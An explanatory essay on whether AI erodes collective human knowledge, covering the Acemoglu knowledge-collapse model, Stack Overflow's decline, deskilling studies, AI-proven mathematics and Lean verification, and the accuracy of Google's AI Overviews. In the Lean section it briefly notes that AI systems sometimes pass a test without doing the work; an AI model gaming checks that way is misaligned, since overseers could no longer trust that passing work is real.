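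The model assumes that context-specific knowledge has no value by itself, so even perfect personal advice is worthless after a collapse. This assumption is hard to accept for real AI assistants. The gardener can follow an instruction to cut off the lower leaves and spray on Tuesday without understanding fungi, because the assistant has combined the general knowledge with the facts about her plot. But Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI relies on what people have observed and discovered. An assistant trained before the fungus arrived may recommend the wrong spray, and if nobody has studied the fungus since, the next version may do no better. The model is therefore more convincing about knowledge becoming outdated than about people being unable to use advice they don't understand.

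The proposed remedy is for a regulator to make AI's personal recommendations less accurate by adding random noise, in up to two phases. If general knowledge had dropped below the tipping point, the regulator would first block the recommendations, so that people had to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovered. It would then allow them again, but permanently cap their accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for policymakers, describes the first phase as a temporary moratorium.

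The calculation behind this policy leaves out most of the harm the policy would do. It ranks policies by average welfare over an endless future, so it ignores losses during a moratorium of any finite length, even if patients go without good medical advice for 20 years. The cap would also be risky to set, because no regulator knows the best level of accuracy or the level that triggers collapse. In very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the way to the collapse threshold, so a regulator who overshot it by a quarter would cause the collapse that the cap was meant to prevent.

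Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that a country leading in AI has little interest in a treaty that limits it. Accuracy also has many dimensions, which makes a limit hard to define and harder to verify abroad. They think rules for a single profession are more realistic. For example, a medical regulator could require trainees to make their own diagnosis before seeing the software's, which would protect learning without making the software worse.

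Better pooling of what people learn is a much more attractive remedy, because in the model it always raises welfare and lets a society tolerate more accurate AI. In large communities, though, each tenfold increase in pooling raises the tolerable accuracy by only about the same fixed amount. In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer doubts that markets will provide the pooling. He argues that companies can sell predictions about individuals but earn little from checking claims and building a shared stock of knowledge. He wants universities, public agencies and civic bodies to do that work, with records that outsiders can audit.

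### Who else could keep general knowledge going

General knowledge reaches zero in the main model because ordinary learners are its only source. Suppose another source adds an amount s each period, so that c + s replaces c in the first equation. If S is 0.1 and the learners contribute nothing, the stock of general knowledge settles at 2 when s is 0.5 and at 5 when s is 5.

One possible source is AI. Acemoglu and colleagues consider "synthetic data", which AI generates without human effort, as when a program learns Go by playing against itself. They show that with any steady supply of useful synthetic data, the stock may fall to a low level but never to zero. More accurate advice still reduces the stock, but this result assumes that s stays constant as the advice improves. In practice, the advances that make AI a better adviser may also make it a better researcher, and s could rise faster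 than c falls. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures and consider the main model's weakest point to be its assumption that AI adds no general knowledge. AI has since proved important mathematical theorems, so the assumption is false in some fields.

It is closer to the truth on the allotment, where somebody has to notice the fungus, but even there a gardener's photograph might be enough. If a thousand growers send in pictures of wilting tomatoes, the company that runs the assistant could map the outbreak before any of them knew there was one. The extension in which AI improves pooling doesn't cover this case, because the AI there pools only what people have learned through their own effort, and these growers would be supplying general knowledge without learning anything. The allotment site would benefit only if the company published the map.

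Older people are another possible source. In the model, everybody in a period is alike, makes one decision about effort and then leaves. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real societies contain several generations at once. Robbins draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that humans live long partly because women past childbearing age help younger relatives. In every population studied, about a third of adult women are past that age and still productive. Experienced people pass on what they know because they care about their dependants, apprentices or reputations, and AI advice doesn't remove those reasons. Their contribution works like s, and Robbins notes that the result about synthetic data already implies that even a small contribution rules out total collapse.

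This is a good criticism of the model's zero, but teaching by senior practitioners may only delay the decline. A senior nurse can teach well because she spent decades dealing with patients. If today's trainees rely on AI throughout their careers, they will have less to teach when they are 60, and s will fall too. Robbins cites work by the economist Enrique Ide on how automating entry-level tasks can interrupt the passing on of tacit knowledge. Robbins's proposal would help in the meantime by creating paid posts for senior practitioners in fields such as medicine and law, who would check AI's output over long periods and turn the errors they find into better standards and training material.

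### The collapse of Stack Overflow

The best-measured case of people no longer sharing what they know is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. An answer posted there stays online for everyone who later meets the same bug, while only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, measured what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared Stack Overflow with four sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had trouble getting access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. All five had followed similar trends before the release. Six months after it, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about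 25% relative to the others. The average fall over the six months was 15%. For questions alone it was about 10%, and the statistical evidence for that figure is weaker.

The decline was larger for widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had more training data. This fits the model well, since people cut back most on asking in public where AI advice was best. The lost posts were not just bad questions, since the scores that users gave to posts hardly changed. People who had posted between 1 and 100 times before cut back by about a fifth, while first-time posters cut back by only 8%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard the estimated decline of 25% as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too.

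The number of questions on Stack Overflow has fallen much further since then. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the site's own counts of 1,336,266 questions in 2022, 108,981 in 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026. The monthly peak was 207,204, in March 2014. AI cannot account for the whole decline, because annual questions had already dropped by more than a third between 2016 and 2022, and new users had long complained of hostile moderators. But the decline became far steeper once programmers could ask AI instead.

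*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines which questions disappeared, using an AI system to grade a sample of 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about 33% of the questions were basic and 15% were advanced. Three years later, about 7% were basic and 54% were advanced. The paper concludes that easy knowledge erodes first and complex knowledge persists. But the number of questions on the whole site fell by more than nine-tenths between 2022 and 2025, so the number of hard questions almost certainly fell too. Losing easy questions matters little if a chatbot answers them correctly. Losing hard ones matters more, because programmers work out something new when they answer them.

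None of this proves that programmers as a group know less, because, as Kallel and El Louadi point out, the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it. *Coding Alone?*, a study of developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that the link between how much a person produced and how much they took part in public exchange weakened over time. It also found that contacts between projects declined less than other contacts. This suggests that programmers are still working things out, but more often in private. Knowledge in another company's chat history is almost useless to somebody who needs it. The company that runs the chatbot may still be able to learn from that history, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this would give the leading AI companies an advantage over newcomers.

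Kallel and El Louadi also expect AI's advice to get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. They call this their theory's most distinctive prediction, though their own equations treat AI's accuracy as fixed. The prediction has not held so far in programming, where Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions but AI has kept getting better at coding. One likely reason is that AI companies can check code automatically, which gives them feedback that doesn't depend on public forums. Gardening, law and medicine would be a fairer test because they have no such check.

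### Why Wikipedia has held up better

Acemoglu and colleagues also cite evidence from Wikipedia, but it is much weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, examined 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020. The researchers asked the model behind ChatGPT to write an article under each title and measured how closely it resembled the real one. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate well should have been harmed most.

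Readers did behave that way. In the first six months after an article's creation, monthly views of articles that ChatGPT could imitate fell by about 29,000 relative to the others. Monthly edits fell by about seven on the same basis, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and articles older than ten months showed no clear effect. These falls are only relative, because activity on the articles that ChatGPT could imitate stayed roughly level while activity on the others rose. Lyu and colleagues infer that activity on the first group would also have risen without ChatGPT, which is reasonable but less direct than observing a fall.

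Other work found no general loss of editors. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared Wikipedia editions in languages whose speakers had access to ChatGPT with editions in languages whose speakers did not. Edits fell significantly in four languages, but ChatGPT was unavailable to speakers of three of them. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), which covers 25 years of the English edition, reports an immediate drop in engagement when ChatGPT came out. On the pages where editors discuss articles and set policy, it found no lasting change beyond what the trend in article edits would predict.

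Motives may explain the difference between the two sites. Most people go to Stack Overflow because they have a problem, and they stop going when something else solves it. People who edit an encyclopedia article usually have no problem of their own that a chatbot could solve. They are closer to Robbins's grandmothers than to the model's learners. But editors may also want an audience, so some may eventually leave if readers keep leaving. Lyu and colleagues suggest that contributors may just react more slowly than readers.

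### What happens to skill when people use AI

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on whether people learn when they use AI. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with their usual materials, an ordinary chatbot, or a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The students given hints did about as well as the group without AI, so the hints prevented the harm but produced no extra learning, despite the gains in practice. The experiment covered one school and a few sessions, with a model that is now several generations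 old.

Adults who use AI while learning a skill for work can also learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz right after the tasks, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assisted group had not finished significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with. The sample was small, and the quiz tested only what people remembered within the hour.

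Even experienced doctors may lose skills they stop practising, despite their training and licences. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compares examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, dropped from 28.4% to 22.4% across 1,443 patients. The study was not randomised, so changes in the doctors' workload or the mix of patients may have contributed to the drop, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts.

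An experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) attracted more attention than any of these. They recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with or without a chatbot, and found weaker connections between brain regions in the chatbot users. Most of the chatbot users later couldn't quote from their own essays. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the experiment to support their argument. Kallel and El Louadi treat it as weak evidence, because the experiment was small and short and neuroscientists disagree about what the brain measurements mean. It is also not very surprising that people couldn't remember essays that a chatbot largely wrote.

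### When AI helps people learn

AI can also improve learning. The most careful survey of the evidence, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, November 2026 edition), contains evidence that AI in schools can help or harm learning. Of the 1,686 papers in its collection, only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Among the 868 newest, 201 tried to test cause and effect through randomised trials or close substitutes, but only 32 met the review's standard.

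Several of the 52 studies report gains in learning. Two experiments, one by Anand and Idan and the other by Contractor and Reyes, found that American college students who studied unfamiliar material with ordinary chatbots did better on later tests without AI. Heldreth and colleagues found that American high school students learned more from an interactive AI tool than from a digital textbook, and still did better several days later. Other trials of AI tutors and hint systems found no benefit over ordinary materials. Students often enjoyed the AI version more even when they learned no more from it, so enjoyment is a poor guide to whether a tool teaches anything.

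How students use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when it explains material or guides practice than when it produces the work. In an experiment on Brazilian undergraduates, AI helped students finish a presentation faster but lowered their scores on a surprise test of the concepts. Canadian beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but understood little of the resulting code. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who mainly had the chatbot draft their essays wrote better ones while they had it, but the advantage vanished when they later wrote without it. This finding is exploratory because the students chose how to use the chatbot.

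An assistant that teaches the gardener to recognise blight gives her something to tell her neighbours, but one that only prescribes a spray does not. Acemoglu and colleagues focus on the second kind in their model because they expect personal recommendations to be the main attraction of new AI systems. If people mostly used AI as a tutor, c could rise instead of falling.

Good tutoring may also need people. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026), an Education Week article, reports emerging research in which having a human tutor involved was a key factor in how well AI-assisted tutoring worked. More sweeping claims in AI's favour deserve suspicion. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a review that found fatal flaws in recent meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others) that gave AI high marks. The better trials are limited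 too, as most of the student experiments in the Stanford review took place in universities rather than schools. Where gains persisted in the American studies, the follow-up tests came between three days and a week later. No experiment has followed learners for anything close to the generations the model covers.

Researchers also tend to tell participants in experiments how to use AI, which leaves open what people do on their own. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose work is in the Stanford review, offer some evidence from an online mathematics platform in the United States. Some of its practice problems were plain text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, and others relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems relative to the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests,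 where using a chatbot would have been difficult.

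## What happens when AI makes the discoveries

A decline in human learning would do less damage if AI could itself add to general knowledge, and it now does so in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved many theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for years, and in some cases for decades.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results from AI systems and from people relying heavily on them. That is more than were solved between 1992 and 2025, and no more than four were solved in any earlier year. The ranking measures fame, which is only a rough guide to importance. It also leaves out questions nobody has thought to ask, so it is evidence that AI can answer mathematicians' questions but not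 that it can choose good ones of its own.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that counterexamples also made up about a fifth (78 of 372) of the results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. AI's results would be less impressive if most were counterexamples, because a single counterexample disproves a general claim and a computer can check a great many cases.

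That release was the largest single batch. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, so the 372 results amount to a success rate of roughly 9%. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 more had needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics. A human mathematician who failed at nine problems out of ten might lose years of work, but a company can tolerate that rate because the attempts are cheap and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

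The new proofs still draw on human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses from mathematicians, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. He found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. This fits Farrell and Shalizi's view that language models carry human knowledge in a new form. But nobody had solved those two problems with the trick before, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". He also remarks that mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. If applying an old idea to a new problem counts as discovery when people do it, it should also count when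 AI does it.

### The Yang–Mills proof from start to finish

A research community has to decide which questions are worth asking, find answers, check them and understand them. AI could take over one of these jobs and leave the others to people. The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is a good case for studying who does which job, because the people involved have published an account of it.

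People chose the question. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published their theory in 1954. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), Yang recalled in 2019 that the equations seemed to require a massless charged particle, which does not exist in nature, and that he and Mills published anyway, partly because the theory was so beautiful. Wolfgang Pauli had reached a similar result earlier but had not published it. The theory became part of the foundation of particle physics, where it describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists used it very successfully in calculations, but nobody could prove that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

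In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made that proof half of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Jaffe and Witten set out the physics and the problem in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*.

AI found the answer to the first half. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without matter particles. The mass gap remains open. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages and is only part of what the model produced. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes it as a subproblem of a wider result, which also covers the full theory of the strong force and possible completions of the Standard Model, physicists' current theory of particles. (KITP is the Kavli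 Institute for Theoretical Physics in California.)

The proof came with a version in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. OpenAI also gave the material to a committee of five outside experts to check: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had also helped to set the problem. DoNews reports that OpenAI asked such groups to verify the proofs, explain them to human readers, trace the earlier work behind them and decide how to release them.

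The committee gave its verdict on 25 November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer could check whether the formal proof was valid, so the hard question was whether the model had proved the theorem that OpenAI announced. At first, the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

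The experts also complained that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work behind its construction. Credit matters partly for fairness, since researchers win jobs and grants for work that others acknowledge. It also matters for judging how much AI is adding, because nobody can say how far the model went beyond earlier papers until somebody traces which ideas came from them.

The committee kept the proof private while checking it, which caused a separate quarrel. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes the pressure from mathematicians to publish it. The committee announced on 9 November that it would put the proof online, but part of it was still missing, as Lausson reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026). On 25 November the committee released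 everything else it held and marked it as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still think a short delay for checking is valuable, but concluded that the group applying such a rule should not also set it. They want physicists to settle the policy in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society.

Physicists have only begun to understand the proof, and the committee plans to recruit more experts and hold meetings to help them. Hardly any physicist doubted that the theory existed, and Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that physicists regard the proof as firming up what they already assumed. They therefore stand to gain most from learning how the proof works.

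### What a proof checker certifies

To use a program like Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, in steps basic enough for a computer to check mechanically. If the file passes, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. The check doesn't depend on mathematical judgment or the author's reputation, so it catches slips that tired referees miss.

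However, Lean cannot check whether the definitions mean what a reader thinks they mean. Suppose somebody claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their file defines "prime" as "odd". The theorem is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, but Goldbach's conjecture would be no closer to a solution. The weakness that the Yang–Mills committee found was a much subtler mismatch of the same kind. A file can also assume something that it ought to prove, so a careful reader checks the list of assumptions too.

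Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, treats a Lean check of AI-written files as important evidence if people first run some further tests on the code. Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, and AI systems sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the work. In mid-November, nobody had run such further tests systematically on OpenAI's October release. Xena counts 722 papers in that release, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 372 results, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. The three papers that Xena lists as retracted, because of a sign error, had no Lean code.

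Checking that a formal theorem says what mathematicians intended is usually far less work than reading its proof. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean proof is 17 million lines long, as Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, and no person will read all of it. But the statement of the hypothesis is short, and mathematicians agree on it. Yang–Mills theory was harder because experts first had to settle what a formal statement needed to include.

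AI is also making it much easier to check old human mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages as he repaired it, and a formal check confirmed it only in November 2026. In September of that year, AI agents at Anthropic took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable code. Two months later the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. These tools improved very quickly. As recently as May, a paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was full of mistakes.

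### Who will understand the results

Mathematicians accepted theorems they did not fully grasp long before AI could prove any. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had ever fully understood the classification of finite simple groups. But people had written each part of the proof and could answer questions about it. When an AI writes a proof, there may be no one who understands even a part of it until somebody studies it.

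Henry Wilton, a mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, expected to need months to go through the October results in his own area, and found that the quality of the writing varied wildly. Nicholas Williams insisted that the goal must always be human understanding, and pointed out that mathematicians also decide which conjectures are good. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason to care about human understanding. He expects that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 results, they could do many new things with them, some of them useful outside mathematics. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central only if people are unwilling to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

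That condition is the weak point in the argument that human understanding is a practical necessity. An engineer who needs a faster method doesn't have to know why it works, and an AI that can prove a theorem may well be able to find uses for it. Understanding would still matter to people who value it for itself, and to anyone who wants to judge whether AI is working on the right things. But those reasons may not persuade a government or a company to pay for that understanding.

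Besides the workload, Wilton was angry about the loss of open problems, which he described as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries and that gave them long-term goals and a measure of progress. In his view, OpenAI had used up much of that resource at once, while naming no authors, bypassing the journals and saying too little about how it chose the problems or how often it failed. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, writing in a statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson dismissed that objection, comparing it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his formulas. Aaronson is right that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem, but his comparison doesn't answer Wilton's complaint, because Ramanujan did not settle hundreds of other people's problems in a day.

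Young researchers have the most to lose. Henry Bradford, another contributor to the collection, worried that bright people would no longer have a reason to spend years becoming good mathematicians. djbinder compares the situation to that of professional Go players, who could carry on after a computer beat them because Go is a contest between people. But mathematics is cumulative, and a student who spends three years on a problem gets little for it if AI solves it first. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, suggests that mathematicians look at what has happened in neighbouring fields, although he thinks nobody can predict where mathematics will be in two years, or even three months.

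Some of this is already happening in physics. Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 problems in theoretical physics that would each take a leading physicist about a day. The solutions had never appeared anywhere, so no model could have memorised them. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the best models solved about 60% of them in September, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. Huxiu gives Astra's final score as 49 out of 50, at a computing cost of less than $3 a problem, and adds that the model found hidden errors in several of the human solutions. Raju has since paused taking on doctoral students. Physicists have traditionally developed their intuition through years of the kind of calculation that AI now does.

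This is a problem for the plan to have AI make discoveries and people judge them. The five members of the Yang–Mills committee could see that a formal theorem was slightly too weak because they had spent their careers working on such theories. If students stop doing that work, there may be no comparable committee in 40 years. The knowledge-collapse model describes the same loss for a whole society. Students might instead develop judgment by taking AI's proofs apart and asking it to explain them, as the better results with AI tutors suggest. But those trials tested school and college material, which requires far less expertise than the committee needed.

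### Fields without a proof checker

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program can reject bad answers. In physics, only some work can be checked this way. Physicists can check a calculation, but no experiment or computer can currently test the new proposals about quantum gravity that, according to Huxiu, researchers have also used GPT-6 Astra to develop. Huxiu reports that AI has made no major discovery that physicists generally recognise, and puts AI's progress in physics 6 to 12 months behind its progress in mathematics.

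Medicine has no equivalent of Lean either, yet AI does very well on some difficult diagnostic problems. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes Microsoft's study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before they chose a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

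The comparison on very hard cases makes the system look somewhat better than it should, because a hospital would send many such patients to specialists. The result on emergency cases is smaller but probably more important, since those cases are closer to ordinary practice. Both results come from simulations, in which the researchers already knew the right answer and the information was available to anyone who asked the right question. Real patients forget symptoms, and some never come back, so a doctor may not find out whether a diagnosis was correct.

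The study also measured something different from what the mathematicians saw, because diagnosing a known disease, even skilfully, means applying existing knowledge. To find out whether a new treatment works, researchers usually have to give it to people and wait. AI might suggest much better treatments to try, but it can't replace the patients in the trial or shorten a five-year follow-up.

AI's unreliability is a further problem where nothing catches its errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. Kelly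 and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail.

The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the 86% doesn't predict how models do on everyday questions. It does show that a system can do very well on hard problems and still occasionally fail a question a child could answer. In the October mathematics release, more than nine attempts in ten produced no result, and hardly anyone minded because the failures could be discarded. A hospital can't discard its failures that way, because each one affects a patient. As long as models remain this unreliable on easy questions, there is work for people who can recognise an absurd answer, even if they couldn't have found the right one.

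### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Deciding what to ask is the job AI has taken over least. Mathematicians had already stated the problems that OpenAI gave its model, and models did badly when METR asked them to design new tests. But AI can still change which questions people pursue by making some much easier to answer than others.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this effect. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But with AI, scientists collectively studied a 4.6% narrower range of topics and engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues suggest that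 AI draws researchers towards the areas with the most data, which benefits them individually but leaves other questions neglected.

A reduction of 4.6% is small, and the study can't fully separate the effect of AI from the kind of scientist who adopts it. Ambitious researchers in fashionable fields may have adopted AI first and would have published more anyway. Most of the papers also predate AI that can prove theorems, and they often used programs that sort images or predict the properties of molecules. Those programs need a lot of data on one subject, whereas OpenAI's October results covered most broad areas of mathematics.

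Cheap attempts could even widen the range of problems studied. Few mathematicians would risk two years on an obscure question that interests a dozen people, but somebody might let an AI try if each result cost a few hundred dollars. That depends on who pays and what they want. A company that wants to advertise its model has good reason to choose famous problems, while a mathematician with a modest grant could use the same model on obscure ones.

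## When AI's account of the world replaces the world as evidence

Few people will ever read a mathematical proof or run a clinical trial. They hear what researchers have found from somebody else, and increasingly from AI. A mistaken account does limited damage as long as something outside it can expose the mistake. A more serious risk than gullibility is that people stop consulting that outside evidence and AI's account becomes their substitute for reality.

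That can happen in three ways. Suppose a council officer has to recommend whether to close the town's swimming pool:

- She asks an AI assistant what research says about pools and health, and never opens the research. An AI answer has replaced a source.
- She has a model fill in a questionnaire as 1,000 imaginary residents, and never surveys the town. AI-generated data has replaced observation.
- A colleague says her draft is unfair to older swimmers. She asks the assistant who is right, it sides with her, and she stops listening to him. A conversation with AI has replaced another person's judgment.

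In *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981), the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard used the word "simulacrum" for a copy that no longer refers to any original, and he thought modern culture was full of them. A theme park's "old town", for instance, may copy no town that ever existed. Anyone can correct an ordinary bad copy by comparing it with the original, which is impossible with a simulacrum. The idea goes too far as a description of AI in general, since most of what an assistant says about swimming pools does have an original in some journal. It matters more whether people can trace what the assistant says back to that source, and how often they do.

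### AI answers in place of sources

The AI answers that most people see are probably Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results. Google says they have more than 2 billion users. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

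People rarely click the sources cited in Google's AI overviews. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on browsing data that 900 American adults shared in March 2025. They clicked a search result in 15% of visits to results pages without an overview, compared with 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the overview in just 1% of visits to pages that had one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which gives the same figures, warns that they cannot show that overviews reduce clicks. Google may show overviews mainly for searches that a sentence or two can answer.

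*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,000 people installed a browser extension that removed the overviews for some of them at random. According to the researchers' summary in ProMarket, an overview cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8% and raised the number of searches with no click by 34.5%. An earlier version of the results, which Xu and colleagues cite, showed no offsetting gain in user satisfaction.

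These figures are easy to exaggerate. As many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro reported in UCLA Anderson Review. But if overviews appear on roughly 14% to 18% of searches, as the other studies found, most of those searches ended without a click for some other reason. Someone looking up tomorrow's weather, for example, doesn't need to visit a website.

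People say they click the links in AI search answers more often than browsing records suggest. In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% said they sometimes did. Browsing records show clicks in 1% of visits, and differences in the countries and questions covered seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

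The institute's 2026 survey produced two different figures for how many people click from a chatbot's news answer to the original source, because each figure covers a different group. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 4% of all respondents always or often do so, compared with 19% for search engines. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* gives 42% among people who use chatbots for news, who are still a small minority. Only a fifth of people said they trusted chatbots' answers, and only 6% in the UK. This low trust is only partly reassuring, because people can doubt an answer and still not check it. With her report due on Friday, the council officer may use the assistant's summary even if she suspects it has oversimplified the research.

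#### How often the answers are wrong

Xu and colleagues also checked the overviews against the pages they cited. They broke the text into 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% had no support in the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and the other 7.0% did not appear in any source text the researchers could retrieve. The overviews averaged roughly 13 claims each, so a typical overview contains one or two that its sources don't support.

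This is not quite the same as an error rate, because a claim may be true even if the cited page omits it, and a faithful summary of an inaccurate page is still wrong. The cited sources were fairly good, and on average more credible than the other results on the first page. But their credibility did little to predict whether an overview reported them correctly, so a reader who sees a respectable hospital among the links has little evidence that the overview matches the hospital's page.

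An overview at least has retrieved pages behind it. When a model answers from what it learned in training, the reader depends much more on the model's willingness to say that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this, originally made up of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, defines the "hallucination rate" as:

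wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

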